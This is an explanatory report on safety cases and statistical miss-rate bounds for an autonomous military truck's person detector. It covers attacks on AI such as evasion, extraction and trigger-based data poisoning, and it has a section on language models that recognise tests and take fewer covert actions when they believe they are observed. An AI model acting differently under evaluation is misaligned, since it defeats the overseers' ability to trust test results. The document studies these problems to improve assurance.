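A 1% bound on the miss rate applies to the average over ordinary encounters, so a detector could meet it while failing every time in one encounter in 100 and never in the others. An enemy who discovers what those encounters have in common can recreate it at will, and the miss rate may then be 100%.

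A longer trial would do little to change this. Even with a correct bound of one in 10,000, a camouflage net could still defeat the detector every time at a certain angle to the sun.

The Department of Defense requires live-fire testers to include four kinds of attack on AI. Evasion means deceiving the finished system, as the net does. Interrogation and extraction obtain information from the system, which can help an enemy find ways to deceive it. Data poisoning means tampering with the data used for training, validation or testing. A poisoned detector might work normally unless a person carries a particular pattern, and if nobody in the trial carries it, the detector will pass as easily as a sound one. Poisoned test data could make the bound itself wrong. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires security analyses to cover the data used in development as well as the finished system.

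Worst-case analysis judges a system by its performance on the most damaging input an enemy could produce within stated limits, rather than by its average performance. Suppose analysts take 299 random encounters and prove for each that no change of up to 2% in the brightness of any pixel would hide the person. They could then claim, at 95% confidence, that an enemy who can make only such changes would succeed in at most 1% of ordinary encounters. The claim is sound but narrow, because a real enemy would use a net or smoke, which the 2% limit doesn't cover, and would also choose the encounter.

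For larger changes, the project can have specialists search for successful attacks. This doesn't produce a bound, but each attack they find reveals something to correct or a condition to avoid. A second sensor is probably more useful than either kind of analysis, if the same trick does not defeat both sensors. Metal mesh in a camouflage net, for instance, might also hide a soldier from the radar.

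Stopping is not always the safe response to an attack. The Ministry of Defence asks projects to consider whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which means it keeps working in some form. A truck that halts for every unfamiliar object protects people on a training estate, but on a road near the enemy, anyone with a painted board could halt a convoy at an ambush site. The safety case for the estate would therefore not transfer to the road, even if the detector performed equally well on both.

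### What to log and when to reopen the case

In-service monitoring has to count encounters as well as misses, because three misses in 300 encounters is ten times the miss rate of three in 3,000. For each encounter, the log should record the time, place, light and weather, the software version, the detector's score, and what the truck did. It should also record any camera fault and any time the truck spent outside its ODD.

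Misses are harder to count, because the detector cannot report a person it has missed. But whenever the radar brake stops the truck and the detector has reported nobody, an engineer can check the video for a person on the track. If the two sensors fail independently, these checks reveal 99 misses in 100. In fog they would reveal fewer. The army would learn about the rest mainly from people who had to jump out of the way, so those people need an easy way to report it.

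The Ministry of Defence requires units to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", but its rules on monitoring do not specify how many failures are too many. The project can calculate this in advance. Ten trucks meet about 500 people in three months. If the detector misses exactly one person in 100, the army should expect five misses. The chance of ten or more would be only 3%, so ten misses would be strong evidence that the claim is false.

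Waiting for ten would be a mistake. If the true miss rate had risen to 2%, twice the permitted rate, there would still be a 46% chance of fewer than ten misses in the quarter. The safety case claims that the miss rate is below 1%, and the army should reopen it when the field data stop supporting that claim, which happens much earlier:

| Misses in 500 encounters | 95% upper bound | Sensible response |
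|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | Continue |
| 1 | 0.95% | Continue, and investigate the miss |
| 2 to 9 | 1.25% or more | Reopen the safety case and consider tighter limits on use |
| 10 or more | Above 3% | Suspend use |

With a threshold of two misses, a detector that misses one person in 100 has a 96% chance of triggering a review in any quarter. One that misses one in 1,000 has a 9% chance, or about one unnecessary review every three years. This is reasonable, since an unnecessary review does far less harm than an accident. The army should set the thresholds and the dates of each quarter in advance, so that nobody can extend a bad quarter until the figures improve.

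A collision with a person should suspend use immediately, whatever the count. At the target rate of one strike in 100,000 hours, ten trucks would have about an 18% chance of at least one strike in their first year, so a strike would not prove the safety case wrong. But the army cannot know whether it was bad luck until someone investigates.

### Retesting after an update and suspending use

The amount of retesting should depend on which part of the argument the change affects:

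| Change | What happens to the old bound | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of conditions already tested | The project recalculates it | A log of the new mix |
| New terrain or weather | It does not cover the new conditions | Encounters in those conditions |
| New computer, same model | It holds if the outputs and timing match | A replay of the trial recordings on the new computer |
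| New type of camera | It lapses | A new trial with that camera |
| Retrained or replaced model | It lapses | A new trial on unseen encounters, and tests of old behaviour |

The tests of old behaviour check for what the Ministry of Defence calls "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on new examples makes a model worse at something it used to do well. For example, a detector retrained on soldiers in snow might start to miss soldiers in long grass. A fixed collection of hard cases works well for finding such losses, but it cannot support a new bound.

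The new version can run on the trucks without controlling them while the old version continues to drive. Collecting 299 encounters takes about eight weeks, so the army could approve at most six or seven versions a year on this evidence. An assessor who is almost certain that the new version is no worse could require fewer encounters by giving credit for earlier tests, as described in the section on prior evidence.

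The Department of Defense wants test organisations to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the AI, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. An earlier version's bound remains valid only if the cameras and conditions are still the same. The Systems Engineering Research Center, which works for the Pentagon, reported from a workshop in September 2025 that engineers should treat fallbacks, alerts and the disabling of a model as traceable parts of the design. For the truck, this would mean testing the off switch and recording every use.

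The Ministry's rules on monitoring do not specify who may suspend use, so the safety case should. Any operator or safety officer who sees a truck behave dangerously should be able to stop it without asking permission. The unit's commander should have to suspend the fleet when the log reaches a threshold. Only the risk owner should be able to return it to service, because doing so means accepting a risk to life on new evidence. If the commander could also restart the trucks, the person judging whether they were safe would be under pressure to deliver supplies.

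### General-purpose language models

The detector performs one task, so the project can define what counts as an encounter and what counts as a miss. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, respond to whatever users type, so nobody can list the demands on them in advance.

American forces already use such models on a large scale. The Pentagon announced its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025 for more than three million personnel, starting with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the two models were added on 31 August, and that ChatGPT would support unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. Graham (2026) reported the scale of use by late September in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026)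 reported that ChatGPT was approved after months of security testing. Security approval shows that a system can protect sensitive data, but not how often the model gives a logistics officer the wrong figure.

More dangerous uses may follow. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, includes agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's manual on testing AI does not yet cover generative models.

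A project can obtain a bound for a language model by narrowing the model's job. Suppose an army uses one only to summarise vehicle maintenance records, and experts find no dangerous errors in 299 random summaries. The 95% bound on dangerous errors is then 1%. If users start asking about other things in a fifth of their requests, the calculation for encounters outside the ODD raises the bound to 20.8%. The army would have to block those requests or test them separately.

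Vendors also replace their models often. The Department of War wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary buying criterion. It has set up a monthly board that can waive testing and certification requirements not set by law. In 30 days, the ten trucks would meet about 164 people, which could support a bound no lower than 1.8% for a new detector. A language model receives far more requests in that time, but experts still have to check the answers.

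A model can also be withdrawn for reasons unrelated to its performance. Early in 2026 the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's models from national security systems, after the company insisted on contract terms prohibiting their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon's actions were illegal. Any safety case that relied on one of those models would have needed new evidence for the replacement model.

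The Ministry of Defence expects as much confidence in outside suppliers' AI as in its own, and advises projects to consider access to data, algorithms and models when they write contracts. For a language model, the contract should at least fix the version and require notice of any change. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the army could repeat a fixed set of requests every day to check for unannounced changes, though this might miss small ones.

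#### Models that recognise tests

A bound also assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as in tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models which of 746 records of conversations and computer tasks came from tests and which came from real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test record as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. The study did not measure whether models recognise tests unprompted or act on that recognition.

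The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another that found little effect when models mentioned being tested. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were in a test, and could take more when researchers removed that reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

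If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, this matters for a safety case even if it happens only occasionally. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and makes no dangerous errors in them, but makes dangerous errors in 10% of the tests it does not recognise and in 10% of real requests. Its dangerous error rate is then 1% in testing and 10% in use. If it recognised every test, it would pass a trial of any length. No statistical method can correct for this unless the evaluators know how many tests the model recognised and how differently it behaved in them.

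#### Evidence beyond staged tests

Li and colleagues propose that developers report how recognisable each test is alongside its results, and that safety cases account for the possibility that the model behaved differently during testing. This would show which results deserve less trust, but it would not replace those results.

Another option is to make the tests more realistic. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations and having the new model write the last reply. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected whether a conversation looked like a test, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the new one. An army could collect these from its own users.

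Researchers have also found signals inside models that distinguish tests from real use, and changing those signals can change how safely a model behaves. An evaluator could suppress the signals and repeat the test, but this requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of the leading commercial models do not usually have.

The most direct evidence comes from real use. Each month, experts could check 299 random answers from the maintenance tool, and if none contained a dangerous error, the 1% bound would apply to that month's requests. This involves no staged test, so the model has much less to recognise as a test. But the answers are checked after people have received them, so this method is suitable only where someone also checks each answer before acting on it. The Ministry of Defence recommends such expert checks wherever AI supports important or risky decisions.

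Where an error could kill someone, it is better to limit what the model can do. A language model could propose routes for the supply truck while a conventional program rejects any route that leaves the approved tracks or exceeds 15 km/h. The safety case would then not need a bound on how often the model proposes a bad route, as long as every route the program accepts is safe enough to drive. Engineers would still have to consider approved tracks that are dangerous at certain times, such as the one past the canteen at noon.

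## Reviewing a safety case and its bounds

An independent auditor examines the truck's safety case, and the risk owner accepts the remaining risk. Both have to decide whether to believe the case without having run the trial. The best-known failure of such a review in British defence concerned an aircraft with no AI, but reviewers could make most of the same mistakes just as easily with a machine learning (ML) component.

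### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a bay containing a very hot air duct. It is quite possible that no part of the aircraft had failed.

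The Nimrod had a safety case, which had taken about four years to prepare. According to the Review's executive summary, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several false statements in it:

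| Statement in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| The bay had a fire detection and suppression system | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places, and some ducting had none |
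| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 |

A reviewer could have checked the last figure in a minute. If it applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would mean the fleet flew 30 million hours a year, which would take more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. If it applied to each coupling, the reviewer would have had to ask how many couplings there were.

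Crews and mechanics would have recognised the other errors. But Haddon-Cave (2017) told engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped to write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed.

The safety case was also unfinished. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. The project team later classed that hazard as tolerable.

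#### Why the reviewers did not notice

At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the company accepted responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised.

The reviewers could still have found the problem by reading the reports. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of them. The project team did not read them carefully, gave the task to a fairly junior person without enough supervision, and failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser.

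Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This is an informal version of arguing from a trial without a failure, and it has the same weaknesses. The permanent refuelling modification dated from about 1989, so the first 20 years provided little evidence about the combination that caused the fire. There was also evidence against the belief in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod while work on the safety case was still under way.

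Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, giving operators and maintainers a major role in writing them, and calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. He also found that audits tended to examine process rather than substance. An auditor of the truck's safety case could make the same mistake by confirming that a trial report exists, has the right signatures and follows the plan, without checking whether the 299 encounters were independent.

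The Military Aviation Authority's manual also summarises seven traps described by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "approximation to the truth", in which a diagram contains the claim that the project has dealt with every hazard, but cites a hazard log where this is less clear. A box that reads "the assumptions of the bound hold" and cites the trial report would be a similar trap. Kelly also warns that organisations tend to train people to write safety cases but not to challenge them.

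### Sorting the doubts

A reviewer of an ML component needs some way to organise doubts, because there will be many. Burton and Herd divide them by source:

- The environment and the task. Training estates are complicated, and nobody can list every way a person might appear on a track.
- The data. The recordings may leave out some conditions, and the labels may be wrong.
- The model. A network with millions of weights may react unpredictably to an input that differs only slightly from a familiar one.

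They also grade uncertainty by severity. It is mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement, such as a probability, and severe if there is only enough for a partial or imprecise one. If there is not enough for any judgement, they call it ignorance. For the truck, chance variation in the trial is a mild uncertainty because the bound measures it. Whether a detector tested in summer will work in winter is a severe uncertainty until someone tests it. The army may be ignorant of how a future enemy will try to hide from the detector.

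Burton and Herd consider an argument strong only if the uncertainty is mild at all four of the levels described earlier, from randomness in the world to understanding of the structure that produces the outcomes. The reviewer should therefore give most attention to the most severe uncertainty, even though it usually has the fewest numbers attached.

They also distinguish two ways a component can be inadequate. Its specification is insufficient if the requirements omit, for example, people lying down, and its performance is insufficient if the requirements include them but the detector fails to find them. A trial that follows the requirements can reveal only insufficient performance, so the reviewer has to look for gaps in the specification separately.

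Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) wrote *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They ask what it would take to give AI-based systems assurance comparable to that of conventional ones. They propose combining several extensions to existing methods, but expect this to go only some way towards reducing the gaps in assurance. A reviewer should therefore not assume that a project has closed those gaps just because it followed a recognised method.

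### Assurance deficits and defeaters

An assurance deficit is a gap in knowledge that leaves a claim less than fully supported. Burton and Herd describe a method in which engineers write a separate confidence argument alongside the safety argument. The confidence argument covers the context, each item of evidence and each step of reasoning. For each, the engineers give their reasons for believing it, list the remaining deficits and explain why they are too small to matter.

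One deficit in the truck's trial report might be that only one person checked the labels. The engineers could have a second person check a random sample, or explain why the soldiers' position trackers make a second check unnecessary. If a safety case for an ML component lists no deficits, a reviewer should be worried, because probably nobody looked for them.

In the templates they wrote for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues divide defeaters, the specific reasons why part of an argument might be wrong, into two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. If the claim is that the detector misses fewer than 1% of people, a set of recordings in which it misses 3% would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that annotators used the detector's output to find people in the video. The miss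 rate may still be below 1% in that case, but the trial no longer shows it.

If the recordings are sound, the project has to improve the detector or narrow the claim, for example by excluding dusk. If the labels are doubtful, it may only need to relabel the video.

One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. This addresses Haddon-Cave's complaint that safety cases set out to prove that equipment is safe. Bloomfield and colleagues also held two workshops at which people from the Ministry of Defence, Dstl, the United States and Germany looked for defeaters in the templates. For the truck, such a workshop should include soldiers who drive on the estate, since they are most likely to know that people take a short cut behind the fuel store after dark.

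### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built defeaters into a wider method called Assurance 2.0. It requires "indefeasible" justification, meaning that reviewers know of no unresolved doubt that could change the decision. Small doubts may remain if the project can show that they do not matter.

Under this method, each step from subclaims to a claim should be deductive as far as possible, so that the claim must be true if its subclaims are. This confines judgement about evidence to the lowest level of the argument, where reviewers can see it. Reviewers weigh an item of evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For example, a trial of 299 encounters without a miss is about 15 times as likely with a detector that misses one person in 1,000 as with one that misses one in 100.

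Assurance 2.0 also allows reviewers to calculate probabilities, but the results must not determine the decision. According to slides from Adelard's parent company, NCC Group (2024), the calculations are for exploring assessments and trade-offs. The evaluators give their verdict as a written judgement based on the case and other relevant documents.

This is a demanding standard for ML, because Bloomfield and Rushby also expect people to understand almost completely how the system works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. The truck project could perhaps meet the standard for the radar brake and for the truck's response to each signal, while treating the detector as a component that fails at a measured rate. The standard would be hard to meet for a truck that relied on the detector alone.

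No one can prove that the search for defeaters was complete, either. A reviewer may know of no unresolved doubts only because the people involved lacked the imagination or the time to raise them.

### Giving the whole argument a number

Many researchers want to calculate how confident a reviewer should be in the top claim. One reason to do so, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, is that developers of the most advanced AI often cannot simply assert that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. A number would also let a risk owner compare two safety cases or see which doubt matters most.

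There are three main families of methods.

#### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of claims, with arrows showing which claims depend on which. The reviewer supplies a probability for each claim at the bottom and rules for combining them, and software calculates the probabilities of the other claims.

Suppose that a reviewer gives these probabilities to the five supporting claims for the truck's bound: 90% that the tests represent use, 95% that the trials are independent, 95% that the labels are right, 99% that the tested model is the fielded one, and 98% that the developers never used the test data. If the five are independent, the probability that all of them are true is:

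0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.79

Mistakes in planning the trial and labelling the video may not be independent. If the same rushed team did both, a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other more likely. The network can include this dependence by adding a claim about the team's competence, but the reviewer then has to estimate several more probabilities.

#### Dempster-Shafer theory

An ordinary probability does not show how much knowledge it is based on. One reviewer may give the labels a 50% chance of being right because half of the supplier's earlier label sets contained serious errors, while another may say 50% because they know nothing about the supplier.

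In Dempster-Shafer theory, a reviewer can leave part of their 100% unassigned. A reviewer who assigned 60% to "the labels are right" and 10% to "the labels are wrong", and left 30% unassigned, would have a belief of 60% that the labels are right and a plausibility of 90%. A reviewer who knew nothing about the supplier would leave all 100% unassigned, giving a belief of zero and a plausibility of 100%.

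#### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, expresses the same idea as three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They can come from counts. With r successes and s failures, the usual formulas are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

After 299 encounters without a miss, the belief that the detector will find the next person is 99.3% and the uncertainty is 0.7%. The uncertainty falls as the number of encounters rises, but it would be just as low if the same soldier had walked past the truck 299 times.

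### Implausible results and the replies

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA's Langley Research Center tested whether 12 such methods give sensible answers. Where possible, they reproduced the inventors' example for each method and changed it to see how the answer changed. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. Two others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable for this test.

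In one counterexample, a safety argument covered 21 hazards, and a Dempster-Shafer method rated its support at 0.80. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the evidence for one hazard was almost worthless, the rating fell only to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable. The score stayed high because the evidence for the other 20 hazards was good. A reviewer who relied on such a score might have approved the Nimrod despite its fire hazard.

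They next combined 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about its behaviour. The rating fell from 0.77 to 0.08, so it depended heavily on how the analysts chose to divide the hazards.

In another method, based on a Bayesian network, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. A third method could give very high confidence in a hazard log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because the result depended on whether information about their competence existed rather than on whether they were competent.

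Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without strong evidence that the results are trustworthy, nobody should rely on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They did not claim that the underlying mathematics was wrong.

Graydon and Holloway considered several replies. One was that the counterexamples are rare and the methods usually work. This may be true, but showing it would require studies of typical reviewers and typical arguments. Another was that reviewers need some method and nothing better exists. They answered that a number no more reliable than a verbal judgement can do more harm, because people trust it more. The last reply was that calculation is systematic, but some verbal methods are systematic too, and a systematic method can still be wrong.

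#### Adding up the doubts

A newer reply uses simpler mathematics. One method uses Fréchet bounds, which limit the probability that several claims are all true without assuming that the claims are independent. Its developers report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it.

For the truck, the reviewer adds up the doubts about the five supporting claims:

10% + 5% + 5% + 1% + 2% = 23%

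The probability that all five claims are true is therefore at least 77% and at most 90%, the probability of the weakest claim. Because of this upper bound, strong evidence for some claims cannot make up for weak evidence for another. If one essential claim has only a 5% chance of being true, the whole argument has at most a 5% chance of being sound.

However, the lower limit can become useless in a large argument. With 21 hazards and a 5% doubt about each, the doubts add up to 105%, so the lower limit is zero. If the doubts were independent, the probability that the whole argument holds would be 34%.

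The calculation can still help a reviewer decide what to ask for next. Suppose that conservative Bayesian inference gives a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%, provided that all five supporting claims are true. Adding the remaining 5% to the other doubts gives 28%, so there is at least a 72% chance that the miss rate is below 1%. A longer trial of the same kind could remove at most 5 points of doubt, but better evidence that the trial resembles use could remove 10.

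All of these percentages are judgements, so the comparison is only as good as those judgements. Setting a pass mark such as 90% would be a mistake because it would give suppliers a strong incentive to assign optimistic figures. It is much safer to use the numbers to compare doubts and leave the verdict to a named person, as in Assurance 2.0.

### Whether safety cases improve decisions

The evidence that safety cases lead to better decisions is thin, and most of it comes from inquiries, audits and expert opinion. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the Nimrod, and he still considers safety cases invaluable. This is an informed judgement, but nobody can test what would have happened.

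Military Aviation Authority audits found that people often did not understand how to develop or use a good safety case, and that many cases were collections of evidence without a coherent argument. These findings concern how well organisations apply the method, so they do not show whether a good safety case is better than another kind of review.

Studies of confidence methods are small. In one that Graydon and Holloway describe, 31 master's students assessed steps in arguments on a five-point scale. When a student assessed the same step twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The method's answers differed from the students' by about the same amount. However, the researchers had used the same students' answers to set up the method, and agreement with the students does not show that the method's answers are correct.

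In another study, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about a method. Thirteen then agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight were neutral. They had no data on its accuracy, so the study shows only that the method appealed to most of them. In separate interviews, practitioners preferred verbal methods to numerical ones. They worried about the extra work, the lack of guidance and whether they could trust the results.

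Accident records are unlikely to be enough to establish whether safety cases prevent fatal accidents. Suppose that one project in 100 has a fatal accident that a good review would have prevented, and that safety cases halve this rate. A study would need about 4,700 projects with safety cases and 4,700 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Safety cases are also usually confidential, which would make such a study harder to carry out.

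An experiment using evidence with deliberate errors would be more practical. Researchers could give the same evidence to two groups of reviewers, provide only one group with a structured argument, and count the errors each group found. The Ministry of Defence could run the experiment with its own auditors, using a trial report in which, for example, some encounters appear in both the training and the test data. The results would also show which auditors needed more training.

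### Checking a submitted bound

A reviewer can easily find many errors in a bound without waiting for such an experiment. Suppose the truck's supplier submits a new claim that the detector misses at most 0.5% of people, at 95% confidence, based on 600 encounters without a miss. The target is 1%, so the margin seems comfortable.

#### Recompute it

The reviewer should ask for the record of each encounter, count the encounters and misses, and repeat the calculation:

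1 − 0.05^(1/600) = 0.498%

The arithmetic is correct. The reviewer should also watch a random sample of the recordings. If one record in 20 contains an error, a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

A bad answer is a percentage without the counts behind it, or a figure that nobody can reproduce with the stated formula. A discrepancy may have a harmless cause, and the one in Dong and colleagues' results is probably due to a wrong column heading. The reviewer still should not accept the figure until someone has explained it.

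#### Find the unit of trial

The reviewer should ask what counts as one trial, and how many different people, days and places the trials covered. Suppose that 40 soldiers each walked in front of the truck 15 times. In the worst case, there are only 40 independent trials, and the bound is 7.2%. The right bound is probably somewhere between 0.5% and 7.2%, but the reviewer cannot tell where from a test with no misses.

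A bad answer is "we tested it on 30,000 images". Another is that the encounters are independent because each has its own video file.

#### Trace the test data

The reviewer needs the date of each recording, the date the developers froze the model, and a list of every time anyone ran a model on the test data. Suppose the list shows six versions and the supplier submitted the best one. If all six existed before the first run, correcting for testing several versions raises the bound to 0.79%. Otherwise, the supplier probably needs new data.

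If a reviewer asks how the supplier used the test data, "we never trained on it" is a bad answer. It may be true, but the developers could still have used the data to choose between versions. It is also a bad sign if the supplier has no list of runs.

#### Ask what the supplier excluded

Suppose the trial originally had 612 encounters and the team removed 12 because of camera faults or poor light. If the detector missed all 12 people, the bound is 3.2%. Just two misses among them would put the bound slightly above 1%.

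The team can reasonably exclude some encounters, such as one in which a soldier never entered the truck's path. But cameras will develop faults in service too, so if the team excludes encounters with camera faults, the claim covers only trucks with working cameras. The safety case then has to deal with camera faults elsewhere.

The worst reason for excluding encounters from the trial data is that someone judged them "unrepresentative" after seeing the detector's results. The supplier should have written the exclusion rules before the trial, and someone who had not seen the results should have applied them.

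#### Look for counter-evidence

The reviewer should talk to drivers and mechanics, and read defect reports, earlier trial results and the logs from any trucks already in use. Suppose a unit has been running the detector on trucks with human drivers, and the detector missed 4 out of 200 people. If the true miss rate were 0.5%, the chance of 4 or more misses would be only about 2%.

The unit's results and the trial results do not seem to come from the same conditions. The unit's results alone give a bound of 4.5%. Adding them to the trial gives 4 misses in 800 and a bound of 1.1%, which looks like a narrow failure and hides the difference between the two sets. The reviewer should find out what was different before anyone combines the figures.

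"We found no counter-evidence" is a bad answer if the supplier cannot describe the search. It is also a bad answer to excuse each miss separately, for example by blaming a dirty lens, an unusual coat or a low sun, because these conditions will all occur again.

#### Test each assumption

Finally, the reviewer should calculate how the bound changes when each assumption fails and how large a failure would push the bound above the target. Each row below starts from the submitted 600 encounters and changes only one assumption.

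| Assumption | Example of failure | Bound | What takes it above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encounters are independent | 40 soldiers, each always found or always missed | 7.2% | Fewer than 299 independent encounters |
| The supplier tested one version | The best of six existing versions | 0.79% | 21 versions |
| The exclusions were justified | All 12 excluded people were misses | 3.2% | 2 misses among the 12 |
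| The record includes everyone present | It omits 3 people whom the detector missed | 1.3% | 2 such people |
| The trial resembles use | Some kinds of encounter are three times as common in use | Up to 1.5% | Slightly more than twice as common |
| The truck stays in its operational design domain (ODD) | 2% of encounters are outside it, and the detector misses everyone there | 2.5% | Slightly more than 0.5% of encounters |

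Small problems can also combine to raise the bound. If the supplier tested six versions and the record omits one person whom the detector missed, the bound is 1.1%, whereas either problem alone would give 0.79%.

A sensitivity analysis that changes only the confidence level is a bad answer. Moving from 95% to 99% raises the bound from 0.50% to 0.76%, which makes the claim look robust without testing any of the assumptions in the table.

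The last column shows where more evidence would be most useful to the risk owner. The supplier is unlikely to have tested 21 versions on the same data if it kept a proper list of runs. It is much more plausible that slightly more than one encounter in 200 will happen in fog or off the approved tracks. The risk owner could therefore accept the detector on condition that the truck stops reliably when it leaves its ODD, and ask for evidence of that before paying for another 600 encounters in good weather.
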